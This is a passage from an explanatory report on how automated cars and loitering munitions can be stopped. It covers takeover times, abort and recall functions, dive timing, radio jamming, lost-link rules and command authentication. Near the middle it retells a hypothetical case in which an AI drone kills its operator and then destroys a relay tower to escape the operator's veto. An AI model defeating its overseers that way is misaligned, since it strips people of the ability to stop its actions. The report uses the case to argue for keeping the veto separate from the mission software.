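| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent, and suppresses braking |
| about 1 | The operator looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the car begins to slow gently |
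| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel, which disconnects the system |

The car hit her at 39 mph, or about 63 km/h. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Uber added the one-second suppression because it was worried about false alarms. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to intervene. If full braking could still prevent a collision after that second, the car would brake fully. If not, the car would only alert the operator and slow down gradually, so the designers relied most on the operator when there was the least time to act.

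Braking immediately at the 1.2-second mark would have been too late to avoid the collision, but it would have reduced the car's speed. If the car had slowed by 7 metres per second every second from then on, it would have hit Herzberg at about 28 km/h. Uber had also turned off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, so that the two wouldn't interfere with each other.

The crash also resulted from the operator's inattention. She had been watching a television programme on a phone and had looked away for most of the final seconds. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors. But it also treated her inattention as a predictable effect of automation that Uber had done too little to prevent. Uber afterwards removed the suppression and put a second person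 in each car. In 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving business. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The same suppression could occur in a weapon's abort function. Its designer might add a short pause or a confirmation screen so that a stray touch would not cancel an attack. Either would delay the abort after the operator had decided on it.

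### Tesla Autopilot: less than a second, or eight seconds

NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into emergency vehicles and other vehicles stopped on or beside the road. When the agency upgraded the investigation in June 2022, it had examined 16 such crashes. On average, Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact.

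People have suspected that Autopilot released control just before impact to keep it out of the crash statistics. That would not work for the reports NHTSA has required since 2021, which cover crashes where the system was in use at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. But the release comes too late to serve as a handover. In less than a second, a car at 100 km/h covers less than 28 metres, and its driver could do little more than begin to brake.

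In the Autopilot crashes where video was available, NHTSA found that the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact. That is enough time for an attentive driver to slow down or change lanes. Most of the drivers did neither, although Autopilot's checks generally showed that they were keeping their hands on the wheel as required.

The larger review that NHTSA published in April 2024 supports the same conclusion. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. It concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

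Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 for a software update that added more warnings and checks. NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024 but immediately opened another to find out whether the recall had solved the problem. More crashes had occurred in updated cars. The second investigation was still open in late 2025.

### Ford BlueCruise: a stationary car at night

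Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways, while a camera checks that they are looking at the road. In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using the system hit a stationary car on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed its driver. In March, another Mach-E killed two people beside stopped cars in Philadelphia. Both Fords were travelling at more than 70 mph at night. The NTSB investigated both crashes, and NHTSA opened an investigation of the system.

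NHTSA reported in January 2025 that Ford had designed the system to disregard some stationary objects at 62 mph and above to avoid false braking. The agency then upgraded its investigation, which covered about 129,000 cars, to the stage that can lead to a recall.

If a car is doing 70 mph (31.3 metres per second) towards a stopped, unlit car that the driver can first make out at 80 metres, impact is 2.6 seconds away. Even braking at 9 metres per second squared, the car needs 54 metres to stop, so the driver has to be braking fully within 0.8 seconds of first seeing the obstacle. The driver would have to be looking at the road and also recognise at once that the shape ahead was stationary, and the experiment with the video clips suggests that people judge relative speed slowly.

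In the Tempe, Autopilot and BlueCruise crashes, the companies relied on the driver to take over in situations their automation handled badly. Any signal from the automation in the final second came too late, since nearly every average takeover time in the pooled experiments is longer than that. The driver's real chance to act came earlier, when the hazard was already visible but nothing in the car had drawn attention to it. That period ranged from several seconds in many of the Autopilot crashes to perhaps less than one second for an unlit car at night. A system that requests a takeover ten seconds ahead gives even a distracted driver a reasonable chance, but it must detect situations it can't handle that far in advance.

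## Abort and recall functions in today's drones and munitions

A munition with an abort function keeps flying itself after the operator's command, unlike a car that asks its driver to take over. Makers have sold such functions for more than a decade, but they publish little about how late the operator can abort and what the weapon does afterwards.

### Weapons that an operator can call off

AeroVironment's datasheet for its anti-tank munition, *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2025), lists a patented wave-off and the ability to attack again, but doesn't specify how late in an attack the operator can use them. According to the announcement on ASDNews, operators can cancel within seconds of impact and abort "at any time". The second claim can't be literally true, since a munition one metre above its target has no room to turn away. The company's web page for the munition, also titled *Switchblade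 600 Block 2*, advertises software that detects and classifies targets, including people. The company says the software also speeds up attacks, which would leave the operator less time to notice a mistake.

The Harop, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a much larger munition that can search for nine hours. According to IAI's *HAROP* (2025), a remote operator supervises it and can abort the attack "if required". Bode and Watts quote an earlier description from the company, in which the operator can then attack again with the same munition. According to Deagel, an online weapons database, the Harop goes back to loitering between the aborted attack and the next one. Deagel should be used with some caution because it gives the Harop's length as 2.5 millimetres.

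IAI's smaller Mini Harpy can home in on radar emissions or use a camera. *MINI HARPY* (IAI, 2025) lists abort and re-attack functions and a "man in the loop", as well as automatic search and engagement. When IAI announced the munition in 2019, the defence publisher Janes quoted its claim that operators keep control "up to the last moment" and can stop an attack at any stage. Elsewhere on its website, IAI offers fully autonomous operation as an option. It is unclear whether the abort command still works in that mode, or whether anyone would be watching in time to use it.

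The original Harpy works without further human input after launch. IAI's *HARPY NG* (2025) calls it "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget". A person chooses the area and the kinds of radar signal to look for, and the munition's software picks the particular radar. Bode and Watts explain that the Harpy can abandon its dive and return to loitering if the radar stops transmitting, so the enemy radar operator may be the person best able to stop an attack. IAI later developed a data link through which an operator can designate targets, but this does not necessarily mean that the operator can also send a stop command.

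The operator of a Hero-120, a munition from the Israeli company UVision, can abort an attack until "shortly before impact", according to the reference entry *UVision Hero-120*. The munition then goes back to loitering. If the battery lasts, the operator can fly it back to the launch area, where it lands by parachute.

Cruise missiles can have similar functions. The Delilah, an Israeli air-launched missile, sends its camera picture to the crew over a data link. If the target looks wrong on the final approach, the crew can order the missile to go around and try again. Its engine lets it climb back up, which a gliding bomb could not do. The US Navy's Tomahawk has been able to receive new orders by satellite since its Block IV version entered service in 2004. According to the Navy, a controller can send it to any of 15 preloaded alternative targets or to new coordinates. At about 880 km/h, a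 Tomahawk takes nearly two hours to fly 1,600 km, which leaves far more time for a change of mind than a dive does. But because it cannot land, redirecting it only changes where it comes down.

The American company Teledyne FLIR designed its Rogue 1 munition so that soldiers can reuse it if it has not attacked. In Shephard's *Teledyne FLIR white paper provides guidance on reusable loitering munitions* (2025), a company official describes a mechanical fuze (the device that sets off the warhead) that lets the operator disarm and recover the munition "during or after flight". An indicator shows soldiers when they can safely approach the landed munition.

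The YFQ-44A, a prototype uncrewed fighter from the American company Anduril, first flew in October 2025. SETA's *Next in Aerial Autonomous Weapons*, an opinion piece from a Turkish research institute, quotes an Anduril vice president as saying that the aircraft flies its planned mission without help and then "returns to land at the push of a button", with an operator on the loop. Recalling the aircraft this way would not recall a missile it had already fired.

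| Weapon | Stop command | Latest moment it works | State it ends in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | Wave-off | "Within seconds of impact" | In flight, able to attack again | AeroVironment and ASDNews (maker's claims) |
| Harop | Abort | Unknown | Loitering | IAI (maker's claim); Deagel for the end state |
| Mini Harpy | Abort | "Up to the last moment" | In flight, able to attack again | IAI and Janes (maker's claims) |
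| Hero-120 | Abort | Shortly before impact | Loitering, then a parachute landing if the battery lasts | *UVision Hero-120* |
| Delilah | Go-around | Unknown | In flight, able to approach again | Public descriptions of the missile |
| Tomahawk Block IV | Redirection | Unknown | Flying to another target | US Navy (operator's claim) |
| Rogue 1 | Disarm and recover | Unknown | Landed, with the fuze safe | Shephard (maker's claim) |
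| YFQ-44A | Return to base | Unknown | Landed | SETA, quoting Anduril (maker's claim) |
| Harpy | None advertised; it can break off if the radar goes silent | Unknown | Loitering | IAI (maker's claim) and Bode and Watts |

### How late a diving munition can pull up

The Switchblade's published figures allow a rough check of the claim that it can turn away within seconds of impact. AeroVironment gives a sprint speed of 185 km/h (51 metres per second) and an operating height of 198 metres. Suppose the munition dives from that height at that constant speed, and pulls up with a load of 3 g. The load is an assumption, because the datasheet gives no figure for it. The formula for the F-16's pull-up then gives these times:

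| Dive angle | Whole dive | Height lost in the pull-up | Last moment to start pulling up | Time from the start of the dive until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 7.71 s | 17 m | 0.68 s before impact | 7.03 s |
| 45° | 5.45 s | 37 m | 1.01 s before impact | 4.44 s |
| 60° | 4.45 s | 60 m | 1.35 s before impact | 3.10 s |
| 90° | 3.85 s | 109 m | 2.12 s before impact | 1.73 s |

The maker's claim is therefore plausible as far as the machine is concerned. The last column shows the time left for everything else, from noticing the spades to the first movement of the munition's control surfaces. In a vertical dive, that is 1.73 seconds. The result also depends on how hard the munition can turn. If it can turn at only 2 g, the last moment to start turning in a 45-degree dive moves from 1.01 to 1.90 seconds before impact.

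Speed affects the height lost in a pull-up even more than the time needed for it. The Mini Harpy's listed speed of 200 knots is twice the Switchblade's sprint speed. With the same load and dive angle, it would have to start its pull-up twice as early, about 2 seconds before impact, and would lose four times as much height, about 147 metres.

An operator can gain time by starting the dive from higher. The Hero-120 usually flies at 360 to 900 metres. From 360 metres, a 45-degree dive at the Switchblade's speed would take 9.9 seconds instead of 5.45. But the operator would probably see less detail from that height when approving the attack, and might not notice the spades until later in the dive.

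### Where the weapon can go next

Holding is the quickest end state to reach after a pull-up, since the munition only has to climb and circle. Holding uses battery or fuel for as long as it lasts. A Harop that aborts an attack two hours into its flight could wait another seven, while the smaller Switchblade 300 has no more than 15 minutes for its whole flight. At the Switchblade 600's loitering speed of 113 km/h, a full circle with a 30-degree bank takes about 35 seconds. The operator could use that time to look again at the men by the truck, but would still have to choose a final state.

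Returning to the launch area takes much more energy than a one-way trip, which is what makers' range figures usually assume. The War Zone's *Tank-Busting Switchblade 400 Joins AeroVironment's Family Of Kamikaze Drones* gives the Switchblade 400 a maximum endurance of 35 minutes, of which 27 are left for loitering at a target 20 km away. If the flight home took about 8 minutes, like the flight out, the operator would have to recall the munition within the first 19 minutes of loitering.

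After flying about 20 minutes to reach 35 km, the munition has only 15 minutes of flight left, so it could not get back at the same average speed even if it turned around at once. The Switchblade 600 has a similar limit. At its loitering speed, it takes about 32 minutes to fly 60 km and would need about 64 for the round trip, but its advertised endurance is just over 50 minutes.

The munition also needs a way to land. Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine* says that operators can call off a Switchblade and recover it, whereas the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* says it cannot land for reuse. Popular Science also mentions a rechargeable battery, but this is weak evidence of reuse because soldiers may need to charge a munition before its only flight. The datasheet for the Switchblade 600 describes a launcher but no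 landing gear or parachute, so the Directory's account seems more likely for that model. Any munition that returns must also disarm first to avoid bringing a live warhead back to its own troops.

Diverting means flying to an empty area and crashing there. The munition needs enough battery to reach the area, and someone has to choose the area beforehand and keep checking that it is still empty. A planner could store its coordinates along with those of targets, much as the Tomahawk stores preloaded alternatives. Diverting late in a dive is harder. With a sideways acceleration of 3 g, moving the point of impact by 50 metres takes about 1.8 seconds, which is longer than a pull-up needs in a 45-degree dive, and 50 metres may still be too close to the people at the truck.

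Disarming can come later than any change of course because it requires no fuel or height, only time for the fuze to respond. But the munition keeps falling, and a 16.3 kg Switchblade 600 at sprint speed hits as hard as if it had been dropped from about 135 metres. That could easily kill anyone it strikes, though it should spare the others around the truck. Someone then has to deal with the unexploded munition.

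Self-destruction also takes almost no time or fuel, but it needs height and distance from people because the explosion scatters fragments. An operator can safely destroy a circling munition over empty ground when its battery runs low, but destroying one two seconds from the truck might do much the same harm as the attack.

### Software, flight control and fuze

A stop command can act in three parts of a weapon. One is the mission software, which keeps track of targets and permissions. There, the command removes the target or withdraws permission to attack it. The guidance then has nothing to steer towards, and the munition can go back to circling. The Switchblade's wave-off probably works this way, because the operator can then give the same munition another target. This kind of abort depends on some of the most complicated software on board. If that software has frozen, or has attached the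 target's label to the wrong vehicle, the command may have no effect.

A stop command to the flight control, which moves the wings and tail, can start a fixed escape manoeuvre whatever the mission software is tracking. The F-16's ground-collision system works this way. After such a command, the flight control has to ignore all steering from the guidance, or the two could work against each other, as the pilots and the autopilot did at Nagoya.

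A stop command that acts on the fuze prevents the warhead from exploding but does not change the munition's path. A mechanical fuze typically keeps its sensitive detonator out of line with the main charge, or behind a barrier, until the munition is safely clear of the people who launched it. Arming moves the parts into line, so disarming has to move them back. The US military's fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features, so that one fault cannot arm the weapon by accident.

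The Teledyne FLIR official told Shephard that the Rogue 1's fuze meets this standard and MIL-STD-1911, which covers explosives that soldiers place by hand. The official added that others in the industry were keen to learn how the company had persuaded safety boards to let it arm, disarm and recover the munition. Getting approval was evidently a large part of the difficulty of making the munition recoverable. A fuze that jammed partway through disarming while its indicator showed "safe" would endanger the soldier who went to pick up the munition.

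A designer could have the abort button send a pull-up command to the flight control and a disarm command to the fuze at the same time. If the operator pressed it 0.8 seconds before impact in the 45-degree dive, the pull-up would come too late, but a fast fuze could still disarm in time to prevent the explosion.

### Why test ranges keep a separate way to destroy a missile

Engineers who test missiles and rockets have long needed a stop command that works when the vehicle has failed, so they fit a flight termination system, which destroys the vehicle or ends its flight if it is about to leave the safe area. *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2025) describes how these systems work on US ranges. The vehicle also carries telemetry equipment, which sends measurements to the ground. Engineers often treat the two systems as one unit, but they have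 separate functions and rules. A range safety officer, responsible for keeping the test within safe limits, decides whether to terminate the flight.

The termination path is separate from the missile's guidance computer because a fault that sends the missile off course might also block a command routed through that computer. A fault must also not trigger the termination system. The newer designs that Agte and colleagues describe therefore have two firing circuits, along with locks that prevent arming outside set phases of the flight, so that no single failure can destroy the vehicle.

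US range standards require a reliability of 0.999 for the parts of the system, with 95 percent confidence. Engineers would need almost 3,000 consecutive successful trials to show this by testing alone. No maker in the table above publishes anything comparable for its abort command.

Early termination systems received a continuous radio tone from the ground and could destroy the missile if the tone stopped for longer than a set time. Destroying a missile when the signal is lost is safe over an empty test range but much less safe over a town.

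Some newer systems make the decision on board. They use their own satellite-navigation receivers, motion sensors and processors to compare the vehicle's position with boundaries that planners loaded before launch. NASA flew its first test unit on a small rocket in 2006, and US space launches now use such systems as standard. Agte and colleagues report that the other armed services have not yet adopted the technology. A similar unit in a loitering munition could keep the weapon inside its assigned area, but could not identify the men at the truck as farm workers.

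A hypothetical case from 2023 shows another reason for separation. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force officer, told a conference about an AI drone whose training rewarded it for destroying air-defence sites. The drone lost points when its operator forbade an attack, so it killed the operator. When the training penalised killing the operator, the drone destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders. News reports presented this as a real simulation, but Hamilton later clarified that it was a "thought experiment", as Bode and Watts recount in a post for the International Committee of the Red Cross.

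The story is not evidence of how real drones behave, but it illustrates a poor design, in which the operator's veto reaches the weapon only through software that scores better without it. An alternative is a fuze that stays safe unless it keeps receiving the operator's permission through circuits the mission software cannot alter. Destroying the tower would then disarm the warhead, so it would not improve the software's score, but an enemy who jammed the signal would disarm the warhead too. Even without the story, there is good reason to keep the veto separate from the mission software, since ordinary software crashes are far more likely than a drone attacking its operator.

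### How much control operators really have

Bode and Watts's study is the broadest attempt to determine from public sources how much control people have over loitering munitions. It covers 24 munitions from companies in ten states, including eight from Israel and four from the United States. Thirteen are mainly for use against people and unarmoured vehicles, eight against armour and three against radars. Bode and Watts chose them to cover established makers, newer ones and weapons that had seen combat, so the sample is not random. It includes some munitions that never entered service and leaves out Iran's Shahed-136, partly because data on it were scarce.

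All 24 munitions appear to have some ability to navigate by themselves, and at least eight, including the Switchblade 300 and 600, appear to have software that recognises targets. Most also have an abort function, according to makers or other sources. But Bode and Watts describe this function as covering changes between the detection of a possible target and the authorisation of a strike. An operator who aborts during that interval is only declining to attack, so the number of munitions with an abort function doesn't show how many can break off a dive.

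Their main finding is that automated and autonomous functions in loitering munitions already seem to have reduced people's control and judgement over particular attacks. They think this has set troubling precedents for how much control counts as acceptable. They add that gaps in public information make it harder for outsiders to learn how much control operators have in practice. Outsiders may learn from a brochure that a munition can recognise targets, but not whether an army's rules allow its operators to rely on that. Makers also have reasons to stress a weapon's autonomy to customers and play it down before the United Nations.

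The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish munition with four rotors. In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used weapons such as the Kargu-2 in 2020, and that these were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The Kargu-2's maker, STM, replied that the operator fully performs the munition's missions. But Bode and Watts point out that STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" before the panel's report. Neither of STM's statements proves what happened in Libya, since operators can leave an autonomous mode off.

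Most makers give the same answer as STM, that a human authorises each strike. DefendTex, the Australian maker of the Drone40, has promised that its systems will never attack a target without a person's authorisation and confirmation. If makers and armies keep to this, it is a real safeguard, and most of these munitions are not autonomous weapons in the usual sense. But the safeguard does not cover the dive that follows authorisation.

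The safeguard also weakens as one person supervises more weapons. The Polish company WB Group claims a single operator can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions at once for coordinated attacks. If ten munitions dived together at 45 degrees from the height in the worked example, that operator would have 4.44 seconds to check ten pictures and stop the right one.

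## The radio link and what a drone does without it

An operator can abort or recall a drone only if the command reaches it, and armed forces often give drones autonomy because commands may not get through. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) reports that jamming along the front has forced Ukrainian pilots to rely on onboard AI to seek out targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, calls the link to the operator a "tether". When jamming, terrain, distance or the curve of the Earth cuts that link, most of today's drones fall out of the sky or drift off course.

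A drone that can steer itself continues its attack after losing the radio link, when nobody can recall it, whereas one that crashes without the link at least stops attacking.

### How long a command takes to arrive

The link delays the operator twice, because the picture arrives late and the stop command then takes time to travel back.

Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so they cross a direct link of 20 km in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Nearly all the delay on such a link comes from the equipment that compresses, encrypts and displays the video. Satellites can add much more. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, is 35,786 km up, and a signal has to travel up to it and down again:

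71,572 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 0.24 seconds

Receiving one picture and sending one command therefore takes at least 0.48 seconds. Ground stations and processing add to this, and accounts of the US Reaper drone usually put its total delay at one to two seconds. For years, a separate crew near the runway used direct radio for the Reaper's takeoffs and landings, because landing with that delay was too difficult. Satellites in low orbit, about 550 km up, reduce the minimum for both trips to less than a hundredth of a second.

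The table applies these delays to the Switchblade dives calculated earlier, which left the operator 4.44 seconds at 45 degrees and 1.73 seconds in a vertical dive. The satellite rows show how much time an operator on another continent would have left, although small munitions normally use direct radio.

| Link | Total delay | Distance flown meanwhile | Time left, 45° dive | Time left, vertical dive |
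|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | 0.2 s (assumed) | 10 m | 4.24 s | 1.53 s |
| Geostationary satellite, physical minimum | 0.48 s | about 25 m | 3.96 s | 1.25 s |
| Geostationary satellite with equipment delays | 1.5 s (assumed) | 77 m | 2.94 s | 0.23 s |

Onboard software can steer a drone without the radio link. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the Swedish company Scaleout, describes a drone whose software needed about 30 milliseconds to process each camera frame. At roughly 20 metres per second, the drone moved 60 centimetres in that time. Steering onto a moving target takes many small corrections a second, so even half a second of delay is a serious handicap. An operator sends a stop command only once, so a link that is too slow for steering can still carry it.

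### What cuts the link

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the drone uses so that the drone's receiver cannot pick out the operator's signal. Radio signals weaken with distance, so as a drone flies away from its operator and towards a jammer near the target, the operator's signal gets weaker and the jammer's noise gets stronger.

Jamming can block the radio link in one direction and leave the other open. If it blocks the video, the operator may still be able to send an abort, but without seeing what is happening. If it blocks the commands, the operator may see the people under attack clearly and have no way to stop it. A clear picture therefore doesn't prove that an abort command will get through. To know that, the operator needs the munition to keep confirming that it has received test messages.

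Hills and buildings also block radio, and a diving munition descends behind them just when the operator may need to call it off. Over flat ground, the Earth's curve has the same effect. The greatest distance a direct link can cover is roughly

distance in km = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights in metres of the two antennas. If the operator's antenna is 2 metres up and the target is 40 km away, the link fails when the munition drops below about 69 metres. In the 45-degree dive, that happens 1.9 seconds before impact, although the munition could still pull up until 1.01 seconds before. The operator loses almost 0.9 of the 4.44 seconds. A taller antenna or a second drone that relays the signal would restore them, but an enemy can jam or shoot down the relay too.

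### Strikes in Ukraine that continue without the operator

In November 2025, a Ukrainian first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by watching video from its camera, lost its radio link while attacking a probable Russian tank. Amy McAuliffe, who teaches at the University of Notre Dame, writes in Salon that a human had selected the target and that the drone then guided itself through the final stages. This seems to be the strike that a pilot with the call sign Mex described to Reuters. He said his unit could not have hit the target, 20 km away, without the extra guidance. Both accounts leave some doubt about whether the target was a tank. If the camera had shown something else after the link failed, nobody could have called off the drone.

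This kind of guidance is cheap and increasingly common. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* cites a Le Monde report on the TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law that steers a drone through the last 400 to 500 metres even if terrain or jamming cuts the link. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed, intercepted by Russian forces, in which a Ukrainian drone locks onto its target and continues after losing the signal.

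At an assumed 100 km/h, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, more than three times as long as the 45-degree dive in the Switchblade example. With a working link, an operator would have a fair chance of noticing a mistake and stopping the attack in that time. Once the link fails, the operator cannot stop it, however quickly they react.

This guidance raises the share of FPV drones that hit from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, which summarises another CSIS report. Units often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, and a module from The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100. The figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers rather than a controlled trial. Even if they are somewhat too high, a commander would be reluctant to accept a rule that made every drone break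 off when its link failed.

### Drones without a radio for the operator

The Russian V2U apparently looks for its own targets, which goes further than terminal guidance. Ukraine's military intelligence published a description of a recovered V2U in June 2025. The news agency RBC-Ukraine reports that the drone contained a small computer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a commercial processor for AI software. It also had a modem for the mobile phone network, through which an operator could have flown it. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* adds that the modem used a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider.

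Later V2Us seem to lack that connection. McAuliffe writes in Salon that variants recovered in late 2025 no longer contained external communications equipment that would suggest operator control. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* likewise cites Ukrainian technical analysis that found no components for operator control in intercepted drones.

The missing parts are physical evidence, although that evidence comes from one side in the war. The claim that the software chose targets by itself is an inference. CSIS bases it on the onboard computer and on how V2Us behaved in combat, including flying in groups by following visual markings on one another. It concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. A drone without a radio could also fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch. In either case, a drone without a receiver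 cannot get a recall command.

Analysts disagree about what counts as full autonomy. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, found that AI-enabled drones generally still needed some communication with an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a year later, states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", but its next sentence describes the V2U as fully autonomous. It seems to reserve the stricter term for a drone that can take a goal and plan everything else, from its route to the method of attack, but a weapon with much less autonomy than that can still be impossible to recall.

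In July 2026, a strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians. According to McAuliffe, people selected the station as the target area and the software picked the exact aim point. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) appears to describe the same strike, but its headline attributes more independence to the drone. Katola reports that Ukrainian investigators found a Jetson Orin in the wreckage with its object-recognition code unencrypted and still readable. Such code can show what the software was able to recognise, but people alone may have chosen the station.

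Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in July 2026 that his country had carried out strikes in occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses its targets without a radio connection. He gave no date for the strikes and said Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone. An earlier report of autonomous quadcopters near Bakhmut is weaker evidence because, according to other reports, the drones were preprogrammed.

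### Four rules for a lost link

Lost-link behaviour is what a drone is programmed to do when its link to the operator fails. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a similar choice for the loss of satellite navigation. When jamming blocks it, drones made by the company KrattWorks can either return home or fly on through the jammed area until they regain it. A designer has four main options when the operator's link fails.

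| Rule | Military cost | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the attack | Lowest, though the drone may hit a target that the commander no longer wants hit | Highest, because nobody can stop the attack |
| Hold and wait for the link | The attack waits as long as the jamming lasts, while the battery drains and the enemy can shoot at the drone | Low at first, but the drone has to come down somewhere |
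| Return | Jamming alone can turn drones back, and the enemy may follow them to the launch site | Low at the target, but a live warhead may endanger the drone's own troops |
| Stop unless the operator renews permission | Any long enough gap in the link ends the attack | Low at the target if permission expires in time for the weapon to turn away |

These rules can apply to different parts of a flight. A munition could hold if it lost the link while searching and return when its battery ran low. It could continue only in a dive that a person had already approved, which is the exception that matters most to the people at the truck.

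Under the fourth rule, the operator's station keeps sending short messages that renew permission to attack. If they stop arriving, permission expires after a set time and the munition breaks off, so the operator does not have to notice that the link has failed. Whether the munition breaks off in time depends on how long permission lasts. If the link fails one second into the 45-degree dive and permission lasts two seconds, the munition starts to pull up at three seconds and misses the truck. With a four-second permission, it would not start to pull up until five seconds, which is after the last moment to do so at 4.44 seconds, and it would hit the truck.

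A shorter permission closes more of that gap but ends more attacks by accident. Suppose the station sends five messages a second and the munition breaks off after five misses in a row. If ordinary interference blocks 30 percent of the messages at random, about 3 percent of dives end before the last moment to pull up. If jamming blocks 80 percent, about 94 percent do. (Real interference comes in bursts, so the figures for an actual link could be quite different.)

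Missile test ranges have used the same principle in termination systems that could destroy a missile when a radio tone stopped. On a battlefield, unlike on a test range, an enemy has a strong reason to jam the tone, because doing so could destroy the missile before it reaches its target.

### Why a recall command needs proof of origin

An enemy who could forge a recall command could send a whole force of drones home without firing a shot. Each drone therefore has to authenticate the command by checking that it came from someone entitled to send it and that nobody has altered it.

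In a common method of authenticating commands, the operator's station and the munition share a secret key. The station calculates a short code from the key and the message, and sends both the code and the message. The munition repeats the calculation and obeys only if the codes match. A random guess at a 64-bit code has about one chance in 18 billion billion of being right. The message also needs a counter or a time stamp, because an enemy could otherwise record a genuine recall and replay it later.

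The calculation takes a modern processor well under a millisecond, so authentication need not cause a noticeable delay. The operator should still have to press only one button, because having to type a password during a dive would probably make the abort useless.

The keys are the weaker point, since enemies recover drones that crash without exploding. The code that Katola described was readable in the wreckage, and a key stored as carelessly would be too. If each munition has its own key, capturing one doesn't let the enemy command the others. But with many keys, a munition might be loaded with the wrong one and reject a genuine abort command. A crew can catch this mistake by sending a test command before launch.

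Authentication does not help against jamming. If a drone's lost-link rule is to return, an enemy can turn it back by jamming the link, without knowing any key. Jamming can also stop a drone whose rule is to hold, although that drone can resume its mission when the link comes back. The lost-link rule therefore needs as much protection against abuse as the recall command.

### Limits that need no link

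A commander can also restrict a weapon before launch by confining it to an area, a period and a list of target types. These limits narrow the possible targets and times of attack but do not fix either exactly.

*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives" for this purpose. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can leave instructions for treatment in case they become unable to decide. The paper assumes that states will use weapons separated from their commanders by distance and time, and the directives are meant to keep an adequate connection between the commander and the attack.

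In Sweden in 2026, engineers tested a drone that attacked a target within limits people had set beforehand. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes the demonstration by the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors, with software from Scaleout. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, located several possible targets and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive, less than 320 seconds after the mission began. The mission did not need any communication, though a pilot stood by to take over. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a human-drawn map.

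The test shows that software can find and attack a target without a radio link, within limits people have set, but not how it would behave among civilian vehicles or against an enemy trying to deceive it. The standby pilot was also a safeguard that a jammed drone would lack.

An area limit works only as well as the drone's navigation. If satellite navigation fails and the drone's position estimate is wrong by 2 percent of the distance flown (an assumed figure), the drone could be 100 metres off after 5 km. The planner would have to set the programmed boundary at least 100 metres inside the real one. The drone can correct its estimate by comparing its camera picture with stored images, provided that snow or smoke doesn't hide the landmarks.

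Time is the most dependable limit because a clock needs no outside signal. A time limit also restricts how much the situation can change after the commander last checks it. During the 320 seconds of the Swedish mission, someone walking at 5 km/h could cover about 440 metres, and a car at 50 km/h about 4.4 km. People can therefore move into an area that was empty at the start of even a short mission.

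A limit on target types depends on the weapon recognising targets correctly. Scaleout tested its software on three types, a missile launcher vehicle, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle, in what Tom's Hardware treats as a separate demonstration. A weapon limited to these types should ignore a pickup truck, unless it mistakes the truck's covered load for a launcher. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains why such mistakes are hard to eliminate. The most capable AI models will probably have to run on computers outside the drone, which requires a link that an enemy can jam. Smaller models can run on board but do less. When the link fails, a drone may therefore have to work without its operator and rely on less capable software.

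None of these limits accounts for a new order. If a ceasefire begins ten minutes after launch and nobody had planned for it, a drone without a link may still attack a permitted target inside its area before its time runs out.

### Permission that shrinks at once and returns slowly

Links often fail and recover several times in one flight, so a weapon also needs a rule for what happens when conditions improve. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposed one in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. His rule concerns the weapon's permission state, meaning the actions its software may carry out at a given moment without new human input.

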